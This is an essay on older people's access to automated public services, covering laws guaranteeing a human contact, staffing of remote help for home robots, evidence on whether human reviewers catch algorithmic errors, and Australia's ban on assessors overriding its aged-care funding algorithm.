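Australia's My Aged Care has people answering the phones but is still hard to use. Since 2013, it has been the only way into government-funded aged care. Older people have to get through it before anyone assesses their needs, and so before the funding algorithm affects them. The Office of the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Review of My Aged Care* (2025) compares many older people's experience to "navigating a maze". It found that the service was poorly known, too complex, and inequitable for people from diverse backgrounds or with complex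 needs.

The review also found that the contact centre and its workforce were poorly suited to personal support. An agent taking one call after another can register a request, but someone unsure what to ask for may need a person to sit down with them and perhaps call again the next week. The review therefore recommends more staff training and more face-to-face help. It draws on more than 1,100 documents and a visit to the main contact centre, so it is a good source on how the service operates. It is less useful for judging how many people give up, because they leave few documents.

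Each failure of My Aged Care is more serious because it is the single entry point, whereas someone who can't use a supermarket kiosk can go to another shop. The Inspector-General argues that a service with no alternative has to work for everyone. That standard is demanding, but a council that closes its counter and leaves only a phone line takes on the same obligation.

### Does anyone have a right to a human?

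Some governments have started to require companies to let customers speak to a human. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 Californians can demand a live customer service agent. The company must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule the conversation within one business day. The requirement would not have helped Dolores Taylor even if she had lived in California, because American states generally can't regulate federal agencies.

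Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service lets customers ask for a person instead of a machine and sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecommunications, which had a year to adapt, until late December 2026. An older person could rely on it when her electricity bill is wrong, but it doesn't govern pension offices. There, Spain's 2015 law on administrative procedure applies, which lets most individuals choose whether to deal with public authorities electronically. She therefore doesn't have to use a website, but the law doesn't guarantee that someone will answer the phone.

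The Brussels ordinance on digital administration, adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to offer their procedures online and to keep offline access by counter, phone and post. Campaigners for people without digital skills had fought for stronger guarantees. This kind of rule is more useful to older people than a right to an "agent", because it preserves a route that doesn't begin with a machine. A counter that opens for two hours a week could still satisfy the wording, so opening hours and waiting times need rules too. None of these laws mainly concerns contesting an automated decision, which involves separate rights.

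### Remote operators of home robots

When a home robot fails, the person who helps may be a stranger who can see into the room. Some remote operators only look at an error message and talk the user through a restart. Others can send the machine back to its dock, release a missed dose, as in Helsinki's dispenser trial, or even steer the robot's arms. When the company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it planned for remote workers to guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do alone. The company said owners would have to approve each session, and could blur people in the picture and put rooms off limits.

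The number of robots one operator can cover depends on how often they call and how long each call takes. If each robot calls once every five days for six minutes, an operator working without a break could serve 1,200 robots on average, because there are 7,200 minutes in five days. If each robot needs 30 minutes of steering a day, the same operator could serve only 48. A company that promises cheap remote help is therefore assuming that its robots will rarely need it.

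Operators need to see enough to help. If a robot has stopped beside a woman on the floor, a blurred picture could hide whether she is hurt. But even one six-minute call every five days would have an operator looking into her home 73 times a year, for over seven hours in total. A reasonable compromise is to start with the robot's error code and sound, turn on the camera only if she agrees, and decide with her in advance what happens if she can't answer.

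An older person would be more comfortable dealing with the same few operators each time. But if they are all busy, she has to wait while other operators sit idle. A service could offer her regular operators for ordinary problems and connect her to whoever is free in an emergency.

### How many people does the fallback need?

A thousand robots that each call once every five days make 200 calls a day. At six minutes each, those calls take 20 staff hours. Two or three people working ordinary shifts could supply about that many hours, but that may not solve the problem.

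But calls arrive at irregular intervals. If all 200 come at random during 16 waking hours, there will be an average of 12.5 calls, or 75 minutes of work, per hour. Erlang C, a standard formula for phone queues, gives the following waits, assuming that call lengths vary around the six-minute average and that nobody hangs up.

| Staff on duty | Callers who have to wait | Average wait across all callers | Paid hours a day |
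|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nearly all, in a queue that keeps growing | No stable average | 16 |
| Two | 48% | Nearly 4 minutes | 32 |
| Three | 16% | About half a minute | 48 |

So good service takes 48 paid hours for 20 hours of calls. The staff will be free more than half the time, and a manager who sees this as waste may cut one position. The average wait would then be about seven times as long. The calculation also leaves out breaks, nights and problems that nobody can fix by phone. If one call in ten needs a home visit of 45 minutes including travel, the 20 visits a day add 15 hours.

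These figures hold only if the robots fail independently. A faulty update or a network failure could stop all 1,000 at once, which would create 100 hours of staff work. The three people on duty would need more than 33 hours to finish it. Finishing within an hour would take 100 people, and no council will pay to keep that many on standby.

The American helpline had a surge of this kind in early 2025, although the cause was a new law and not a broken machine. Calls rose sharply after the Social Security Fairness Act changed the benefits of over 3.2 million people. In March, when callers most needed staff, 29.4% of attempts to reach an employee ended with a message asking the caller to ring later, the highest share of any month.

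A council can reduce the risk of all its robots failing at once by updating them in batches. If a bad update reaches only 50 robots, the result is five hours of calls, which three people can clear in an hour and 40 minutes. Batching doesn't prevent failures caused by power cuts, so the council also has to know in advance who would be in danger first. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 users would need help within the hour, such as people whose robot lifts them out of bed. Five people could phone all of them in that time. If all 50 needed a 45-minute visit, the council would have to find 50 carers, because nobody can complete two such visits in an hour. It might have to call in day staff and neighbours who had agreed beforehand to help. The list of these users' names and addresses should be on paper, because a network failure that stops the robots may also stop the office computers.

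## Can staff catch the machine's mistakes?

People usually notice when a kiosk or a robot stops working. When a system keeps running but produces a wrong result, a staff reviewer may have to spot the error before it affects the older person. Reviewers catch some of these errors, but in experiments they often miss many others and introduce new ones. They seem to do best when they have information about the case that the system lacks, and the time and permission to act on it.

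### What review has to achieve

Suppose a council's software makes 10,000 decisions about how much help at home older people receive, and 500 of them are wrong. Reviewers check every decision and correct 40% of the wrong ones, or 200. They also wrongly reverse 2% of the 9,500 right ones, or 190. This leaves 490 wrong decisions, 10 fewer than before the review. At six minutes a case, the council has paid for 1,000 hours of review, or 100 hours for each net error removed.

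Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right decisions that they reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. If 5% of decisions are wrong, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. In this example they are 20 times as likely, so review reduces errors only slightly.

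| Situation | Wrong before review | Corrected | New errors | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| Reviewers reverse 1% of right decisions | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| The software is wrong in 2% of cases | 200 | 80 | 196 | 316 |
| Reviewers check only 2,000 doubtful cases, which contain 400 of the errors | 500 | 160 | 32 | 372 |

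When the software improves, the same reviewers can add more errors than they remove. If the supplier cuts the error rate to 2%, review raises the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 316, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions they might wrongly change. Checking only the doubtful cases takes a fifth of the time and leaves fewer errors than checking every case, provided the council can tell which cases are doubtful.

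The totals give every error the same weight, but errors are rarely equally bad. The review was well worth doing if the 200 corrected decisions had refused help to people who couldn't wash themselves, and the 190 new errors each gave somebody an extra hour a week. If it was the other way round, the council should stop the review.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that reviewers can do what governments expect of them. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of public algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, and others require that staff keep their discretion. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, in which staff can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information.

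These policies rely on people to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that they can't do so reliably. People follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Explaining the recommendations is a popular remedy, but it can make people trust a wrong one more. Agencies also often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

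Green also thinks the promise of oversight does political harm. It makes a flawed algorithm look safe to adopt, and it lets the agency blame the reviewer for failures the reviewer had little power to prevent. If an agency expects its staff to overrule an algorithm often, Green argues, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Green also wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) agrees that adding a human doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes, and warns against using that person to deflect accountability.

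One reply to Green is that reviewers only have to recognise some of the algorithm's mistakes, not predict better than it overall. An assessor who has watched a woman struggle on her own stairs knows something that a form may have missed. Another is that much of the evidence comes from volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks online. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, and that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances need human judgement, so the disagreement is mainly about who bears the burden of proof. It seems right to require the agency to show that its reviewers help, since the calculation above shows how easily they could fail to.

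### How people respond to wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

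This doesn't mean that radiologists should work without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on doctors who use it, including a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. Wrong suggestions can badly mislead a radiologist but do little harm overall if they are rare and correct suggestions help.

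The same review shows that doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a trial of written diagnostic cases, doctors with access to GPT-4, an older language model, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Reviewers may also lose skill. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors working unaided found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this drop as a warning rather than an established effect, because other things may have changed between the two periods.

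Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, tested 295 members of the public, not professionals. Participants judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that supposedly came from AI or people. Half of the guidance was wrong. Participants agreed with about 76% of the right guidance and 43% of the wrong guidance, and the supposed source made no significant difference.

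The results from Pearson and colleagues give little reason to think that participants could tell good guidance from bad. The researchers conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it more when it was right. But people in an earlier experiment classified such faces correctly about 67% of the time without guidance, so someone who ignored the guidance would still agree with about 67% of the right advice and 33% of the wrong advice. Participants agreed with the guidance roughly ten percentage points more often than that, whether it was right or wrong. The gains from right advice and the losses from wrong advice cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 66%.

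Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied people closer to a real reviewer's job. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. About a third worked without AI, another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned them that the biased system could lead them to discriminate.

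The warning didn't make participants any less likely to follow the discriminatory system. Without AI, they tended to favour women. They showed no preference with the fair system and favoured men with the discriminatory one. But they didn't follow either system blindly. Even when the system gave one applicant a much higher grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following either system throughout. A small influence on each choice was enough to change the overall pattern. In a benefits office, a manager reading files one at a time would probably never notice an influence that small.

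Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion because participants often rejected the advice in favour of their own preferences. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the advice and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Reviewers in public services may also lack such guidance and feedback.

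### When overrides help and when they hurt

Some of the best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, software gives the family a risk score from 1 to 20, and a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In the highest-risk cases, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Elder care is a different setting, but an assessor who gets a score and decides whether somebody should visit does a similar job.

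After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a technical fault made it miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen, across 11,802 reports. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They had evidently noticed signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except among the highest scores.

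These workers had the advantage of knowing what the caller had said and being able to open the administrative records behind the score. Much of the fault consisted of zeros where the records showed something else, so a worker who looked at the file could see the discrepancy. A subtler error, such as giving too much weight to a true fact, would be harder to find. The comparison also treats the correctly calculated score as the standard, although that score may be wrong about a family.

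Workers in the same county also reduced racial differences. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. It is unclear whether they were also more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but after the county supplied corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate. A council comparing its staff with its software should expect the result to depend on details such as corrections to the data.

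*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) challenges Green's pessimism more directly. It reports a randomised trial in another American county, where teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. In a random selection of the 4,681 cases, the teams could consult a risk score but were free to ignore it. Children in those cases later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other cases, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. The teams didn't simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them work on the family's history and let them concentrate on recent changes.

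The trial compared staff with and without a score, so it didn't directly test whether staff do better than an algorithm deciding alone. Grimon and Mills could only estimate that, because testing it was neither legal nor practical. They found that the teams probably did better than the algorithm would have alone, and that forcing the teams to investigate high-scoring cases would probably not have helped.

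Judges have a poorer record of catching an algorithm's mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A complete ban on overrides, like the one in Australian aged care, would block overrides by good reviewers as well as bad ones.

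Other research on courts is more favourable to human judgement, but it still finds little benefit from giving judges algorithmic advice. In a randomised trial reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), risk scores didn't improve a judge's decisions about cash bail, but replacing the judge with an algorithm would have made them worse. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

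The social workers probably did better than most judges because of how they worked. They had information that the score left out, they knew what went into the score, and they had to discuss each case with colleagues. Judges have extra information too, but they usually decide alone, and their incentives favor detention. They may face public criticism if someone they release commits a crime, but they may never learn that they detained a harmless person. No study has separated these explanations. Still, they suggest that somebody who has visited the older person is a better reviewer than an official who sees only the form that the software has already processed.

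### How organisations empty the role

Even a capable reviewer can fail to catch mistakes if the workload leaves no time to check. Suppose an official has seven hours a day for reviews. Reading a file takes eight minutes, and phoning the older person takes another 20. With a quota of 40 files, the official has 100 minutes left for calls, enough for five people. With a quota of 60, the official has the same job description and the same power to override the machine, but reading every file properly would take eight hours, so the official has to skim and can't phone anyone.

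Actual review times can be much shorter. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months under a system that compared treatments with diagnoses, and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system sped up payment and didn't prevent anyone from getting care.

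Managers can also make it risky for staff to disagree with the machine. The clearest example involves nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth used the tool for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's prediction, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to the average across many patients, it left staff little room for their own judgement.

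Families of former patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

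The 90% figure covers only refusals that patients appealed, so it isn't the tool's error rate, although critics often quote it as one. The lawsuit also claims that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which about 18 would succeed. The other 9,980 refusals may include a much smaller share of mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But they may also include thousands of mistakes that nobody contested because the patient was ill, confused or already home. On these figures, appeals corrected very few decisions, and managers couldn't treat the small number of appeals as proof that staff were reviewing cases well.

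*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a United States Senate subcommittee report on the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. The timing doesn't prove that automation caused the rise. The report also found that a company working group had explored using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad refusals early, or to concentrate refusals on people unlikely to appeal.

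Similar incentives now exist in traditional Medicare. On 1 January 2026, Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six states, planned to run until 2031. Technology companies use AI to help check whether selected treatments, such as certain nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, meet Medicare's rules before it pays for them. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. But the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves on care they find unnecessary, so the clinician works for a business that gains from refusals. Medicare also adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work, which should weaken this incentive. Whether it weakens it enough depends on how often independent reviewers re-examine refusals, including those that nobody appeals.

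Reviewers may also follow a machine because it protects them from blame. Albright studied bail decisions in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judge, who could point to it if something went wrong. Requiring a report only for overrides, the practice that worries Sterz and colleagues, gives care assessors a similar reason to agree with the machine. A council could instead ask assessors for a short reason whether or not they agree.

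### Judging before seeing the advice

Making people decide before they see a machine's advice can reduce its influence on them. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios, then chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded its own answer before seeing an AI recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. Six of the 12 recommendations were sound, and six contained a plausible mistake.

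When the advice was misleading, the group that judged first got 53.5% of the final answers right, compared with 37.3% for the other group. It copied the misleading recommendation completely in 26% of cases, compared with 47% for the other group. When the advice was sound, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2% respectively. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a larger loss of accuracy from judging first.

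The benefit of judging first depends on how often the machine is wrong. If we take Yan's averages at face value, judging first gains 16.2 points when the advice is wrong and loses 1 point when it is right, so it helps overall only if more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. In the home-help example, where the software is wrong in 5% of cases, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel. The method may still be worthwhile there, because the true loss may be zero and a wrong refusal may matter more than a missed improvement. But since judging first takes longer, these figures suggest using it where errors are common or serious.

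Another approach is to show the advice only when it contradicts the reviewer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 members of the public, who judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. An AI system that was right 92.5% of the time also judged each pair. In one condition, participants saw its answer immediately. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs.

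Participants who saw the AI's advice immediately accepted wrong advice in 2.1% of all decisions. When the advice appeared only after a disagreement, the rate fell to 0.9%. But in another 1.9% of decisions, the participant and the AI had made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. Overall accuracy with the delayed advice was 93.2%, not significantly better than with immediate advice.

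The method works less well when people and machines find the same cases difficult. In this experiment, participants' first answers were wrong for about 11% of the pairs that the AI judged correctly, but for 26% of those it got wrong. Similarly, if a woman hides her confusion well in a care assessment, the assessor may conclude that she can manage alone, and the questionnaire may give the same result. To catch such cases, a service also needs to check some of the decisions on which staff and the machine agree.

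In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, letting participants choose when to see the advice didn't improve their overall accuracy either. They asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs and tended to follow it when they did, presumably because they were unsure.

None of these participants was reviewing real cases, so a council should try the methods on its own staff first. An assessor could visit an older woman, write down how many hours of help she needs, and only then open the software's estimate. Keeping both figures would also show how the software affects the assessor's final decision. In Yan's experiment, a record of initial answers made it possible to count how often the group that judged first changed a right answer to a wrong one (10% of the misleading cases) and a wrong answer to a right one (20% of the sound ones).

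### Measuring whether reviewers help

Agencies often report how many of the machine's decisions their staff override, because overrides are easy to count. An override rate of zero is a warning sign if the machine is known to make mistakes. Otherwise, the rate is a poor measure of how well staff review decisions. In the home-help example, reviewers made 390 overrides, a rate of 3.9%, but other reviewers could have the same rate with very different results.

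| Reviewers who make 390 overrides | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers with good information | 380 | 10 | 130 |
| The reviewers in the example | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| Reviewers who pick cases at random | About 20 | About 370 | About 850 |

Setting a target for how often staff override the machine would make matters worse. If managers demanded a rate of at least 5%, staff could most easily comply by changing a few decisions each week where a change looked harmless. A maximum rate would discourage staff from overriding the machine, as the nH Predict targets show.

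A council needs to know how many wrong decisions its reviewers catch and how many correct ones they change. It can find out by planting test cases with known answers among the ordinary ones. Airports have long done this with X-ray screeners, by inserting images of weapons into the scans of real bags. The system reveals that an image was a test once the screener has responded or failed to, which gives screeners the prompt feedback that participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study lacked.

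To test the staff who review home help decisions, the council could take old cases, change the names, and give some of them a faulty result. One faulty result might be that a man who can't stand needs no help with washing. The council would have to keep these cases out of the live system, so that no older person gets a wrong letter when a reviewer misses an error. Staff should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are. If managers use the test results to punish individuals, reviewers will probably start overriding anything unusual.

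If reviewers catch about 40% of errors, the council needs roughly 90 planted errors to measure that rate to within ten percentage points. If 5% of ordinary decisions are wrong, it would have to re-examine about 1,800 of them to find 90 natural errors. The test also needs cases the machine got right, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides every decision would get a perfect score. If reviewers wrongly reverse 2% of correct decisions, the council needs around 750 such cases to measure that rate to within one percentage point.

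Planted errors can only include mistakes their designers have thought of. Designers also tend to choose clear mistakes, since two competent assessors may disagree about whether someone needs six hours of help or eight. The council should therefore also give a random sample of finished decisions to experienced assessors who haven't seen the software's result or the reviewer's. Because a file can be consistent but wrong, some of these assessors should visit the older person.

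The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) recommends that nobody rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. For a council, this could mean giving reviewers fewer cases and better information, then testing them again. If they still can't catch serious errors, the council has to make the software safe enough to work without reviewers, or return the decision to staff.

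## What happens when staff may not change the result?

When Australia's federal government introduced its Support at Home programme on 1 November 2025, it stopped assessors from changing the funding level an algorithm assigns to older people for home care. A trained assessor still interviews each person but has to accept the result even if it looks wrong. The government says this treats people with the same needs alike and shares out a limited budget fairly. Those are good reasons to restrict overrides, but they don't justify banning them. The extent of the harm is unclear because no inquiry has yet counted how often the algorithm gets the level wrong.

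### How the tool sets a funding level

The assessor works through a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool, and can add one or more of 11 clinical tests, such as those for mobility, mood and memory. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, a rules-based algorithm processes the answers by following fixed instructions. The algorithm can find a person ineligible for ongoing home support, refer them to an entry-level programme, or place them on one of eight Support at Home levels. A second algorithm sets their priority for a place.

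Internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the first algorithm. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how well their needs are already being met, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help. The third layer uses regression equations, which multiply each factor by a weight estimated from past cases and add up the results.

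Suppose Beryl, who is 84, has a score of 30 from the first two layers. The third layer adds 4 points for each fall in the past year, 6 if she lives alone and 5 if she has a memory problem. These numbers are invented, and the real equations are more complicated. Beryl lives alone and has fallen twice, so she scores 44, or 49 if the assessor also records a memory problem. If level 5 starts at 48, recording the memory problem moves her from level 4 to level 5.

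An official called an assessment delegate then approves the result. The law gives the delegate the decision but requires them to follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules 2025. If Beryl's level is too low, the delegate therefore can't raise it. The delegate is in the loop but lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

### How the override disappeared

The department began a three-month trial of the questionnaire in April 2023. Assessors completed it 22,002 times, and the department planned to build its classification system from the answers. It asked Taylor Fry, an actuarial consultancy, whether the data were fit for that purpose.

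Taylor Fry reviewed the data but not the algorithm. In forming its opinion, the firm took into account that the department might keep a human making the final funding decision, and it considered whether the system could do without that person to be outside its scope. The consultants thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding directly. They also urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

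The trial collected little data on some conditions. Assessors used the depression scale and the two incontinence scales in under 3% of assessments each (fewer than about 660 times), probably because few people met the criteria for them. They also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. An algorithm built on few examples of a condition is more likely to misjudge people who have it, though this doesn't show that the finished algorithm does.

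Opposition politicians say the tool was rolled out "without a trial", as David Batt puts it in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, while the department points to its 22,000 assessments. They are talking about different things. The department tried out the questions in 2023 and collected answers, but that did not test the finished algorithm deciding people's funding with nobody able to correct it.

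The decision to remove the override came long before the launch. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard it was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget of May 2024. But assessors had expected to be able to apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2026). Lynda Henderson, a consultant on the working group that helped design the tool, called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions.

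On 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, the department planned to issue a revised manual to assessment organisations and telephone each one about it. In its talking points, the department called the new text a clarification, but it also told staff that the circumstances for an override were "now limited", which suggests that they had been wider before. If the tool recommended level 5, the assessor had to accept it. The department also prepared an answer confirming that there would be no exception for First Nations people, although assessors should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

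Assessors may still use the override button to recommend a place in a care home or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care. If Beryl's assessor thinks level 4 is too little to keep her safe at home, the assessor may therefore override the tool to recommend a care home, but not to recommend level 5.

The department's legal argument is that the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and allow no other result. This explains why a delegate couldn't ignore the manual, but not why the government wrote the law that way. The decision to remove the override came before the Rules, so the Rules put an existing policy choice into effect.

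### The case for a fixed result

Human assessors disagree, even when they are careful. After the same visit, one may give Beryl level 4 and another level 6. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* criticises the tool but accepts that experts can differ even when they use well-developed tests. The department says its algorithm ensures that people with similar needs get the same funding. Such consistency is worth having in a national programme whose assessors work for many organisations, because the amount of help an older person gets shouldn't depend on who assesses them.

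When the budget is fixed, giving some people more care makes others wait, and the assessor never meets those others. Suppose assessors see 100,000 people in a year and raise 10% of them by one level, which adds $8,000 a year for each person. That costs $80 million a year, which could have given $20,000 of care to each of 4,000 people who now have to wait. An assessor who has just spent two hours with Beryl will find it much easier to imagine her difficulties than theirs.

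The government also denies that the algorithm replaces assessors. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said this in Parliament and that workers disagreed. Rae has a point about the interview, because the answers depend on an assessor noticing that Beryl steadies herself on the furniture and drawing out what she would rather not admit. But an assessor who notices something that no question covers can't use it to change Beryl's level.

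### The case for letting assessors depart from it

At the Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they couldn't override the algorithm and their written observations didn't affect its result. The department awarded five-year assessment contracts worth $1.5 billion, or about $300 million a year. Much of that money would be needed even if staff only collected answers, but the programme is also paying for professional judgement that it doesn't fully use.

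The argument for discretion is strongest for people whose condition the questionnaire captures badly. Motor neurone disease can take away the use of someone's hands within months, so an accurate answer in March may be well out of date by June. An assessor who knows the disease could allow for this. *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement from the motor neurone disease charity MND Australia, calls for an examination of the algorithm itself, not only of complaints about it.

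Families describe results that seem plainly wrong to them. *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* is a petition by someone whose partner has a brain tumour that affects balance and strength. The partner was on level 3 of four under the old system, but after a reassessment the algorithm assigned level 3 of eight. The couple expect to give up physiotherapy, which helps the partner stay upright. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reports on a woman whose father died after the system classed him as a low priority. These cases show how a low result can affect a family, but not how common mistakes are or whether an assessor would have decided differently.

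The number of people asking for a review is more informative, but it also needs careful interpretation. Batt cites 989 requests in the first five months, against 170 in all of 2024–25, so the monthly rate rose from about 14 to nearly 200. A new programme with new levels would have produced more disputes anyway, and publicity encourages people to complain. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of more than 200,000 a year, only about 1.2% of people assessed asked for a review.

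Aged Care Guide, a consumer website, gives these outcomes for 541 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on (59%), but this is not the algorithm's error rate, just as the share of successful appeals was not nH Predict's. Reviewers presumably have to apply the same Rules as everyone else. If so, they can correct a wrong answer on the form but can't grant a level that the answers don't support. The 132 changes would then mostly reflect recording mistakes, and reviewers would be unable to correct the result when the algorithm assigned the wrong level to accurate answers.

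The department defends its tool partly on the grounds that the 11 clinical tests are validated. Open Forum objects that each test has its own error rate and that the errors accumulate. If every test were wrong 5% of the time and the errors were independent, someone who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong result (1 − 0.95¹¹). This figure overstates the problem because few people take every test, some errors cancel out, and an error matters only if it moves the person across a boundary between levels. The more serious weakness is that, according to Open Forum, nobody has studied how well the combined assessment predicts the services people later need.

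### Does consistency need a ban?

The algorithm gives the same result only when it receives the same answers. Suppose two assessors each have a 15% chance of missing Beryl's memory problem. The chance that only one of them records it is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26%. Under the invented formula, they would put her on different levels that often, even though neither has overridden anything. Better training and clearer questions would reduce this variation, but a ban on overrides has no effect on it.

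A ban may even make the variation harder to see. An assessor who believes that Beryl needs level 5 can't change the level, but can decide that her occasional confusion counts as a memory problem. A conscientious assessor might see this as giving her the benefit of the doubt. A stricter one would leave the answer as it was, so Beryl's level would again depend on who visited her. An override would leave a record of who made it and why, but a generous answer looks just like an accurate one. It also distorts the data that the department says it will use to refine the algorithm.

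Consistent rules can also make the same mistake for everyone. If the equations give too little weight to fast-progressing illness, everybody with such an illness gets too little support, in every state and from every assessor. Critics of discretion sometimes treat variation as the only kind of error, presumably because it is easier to see. Different results for similar people look unfair on paper, but a system appears to work when it gives a hundred people the same result, even if that result is a level too low.

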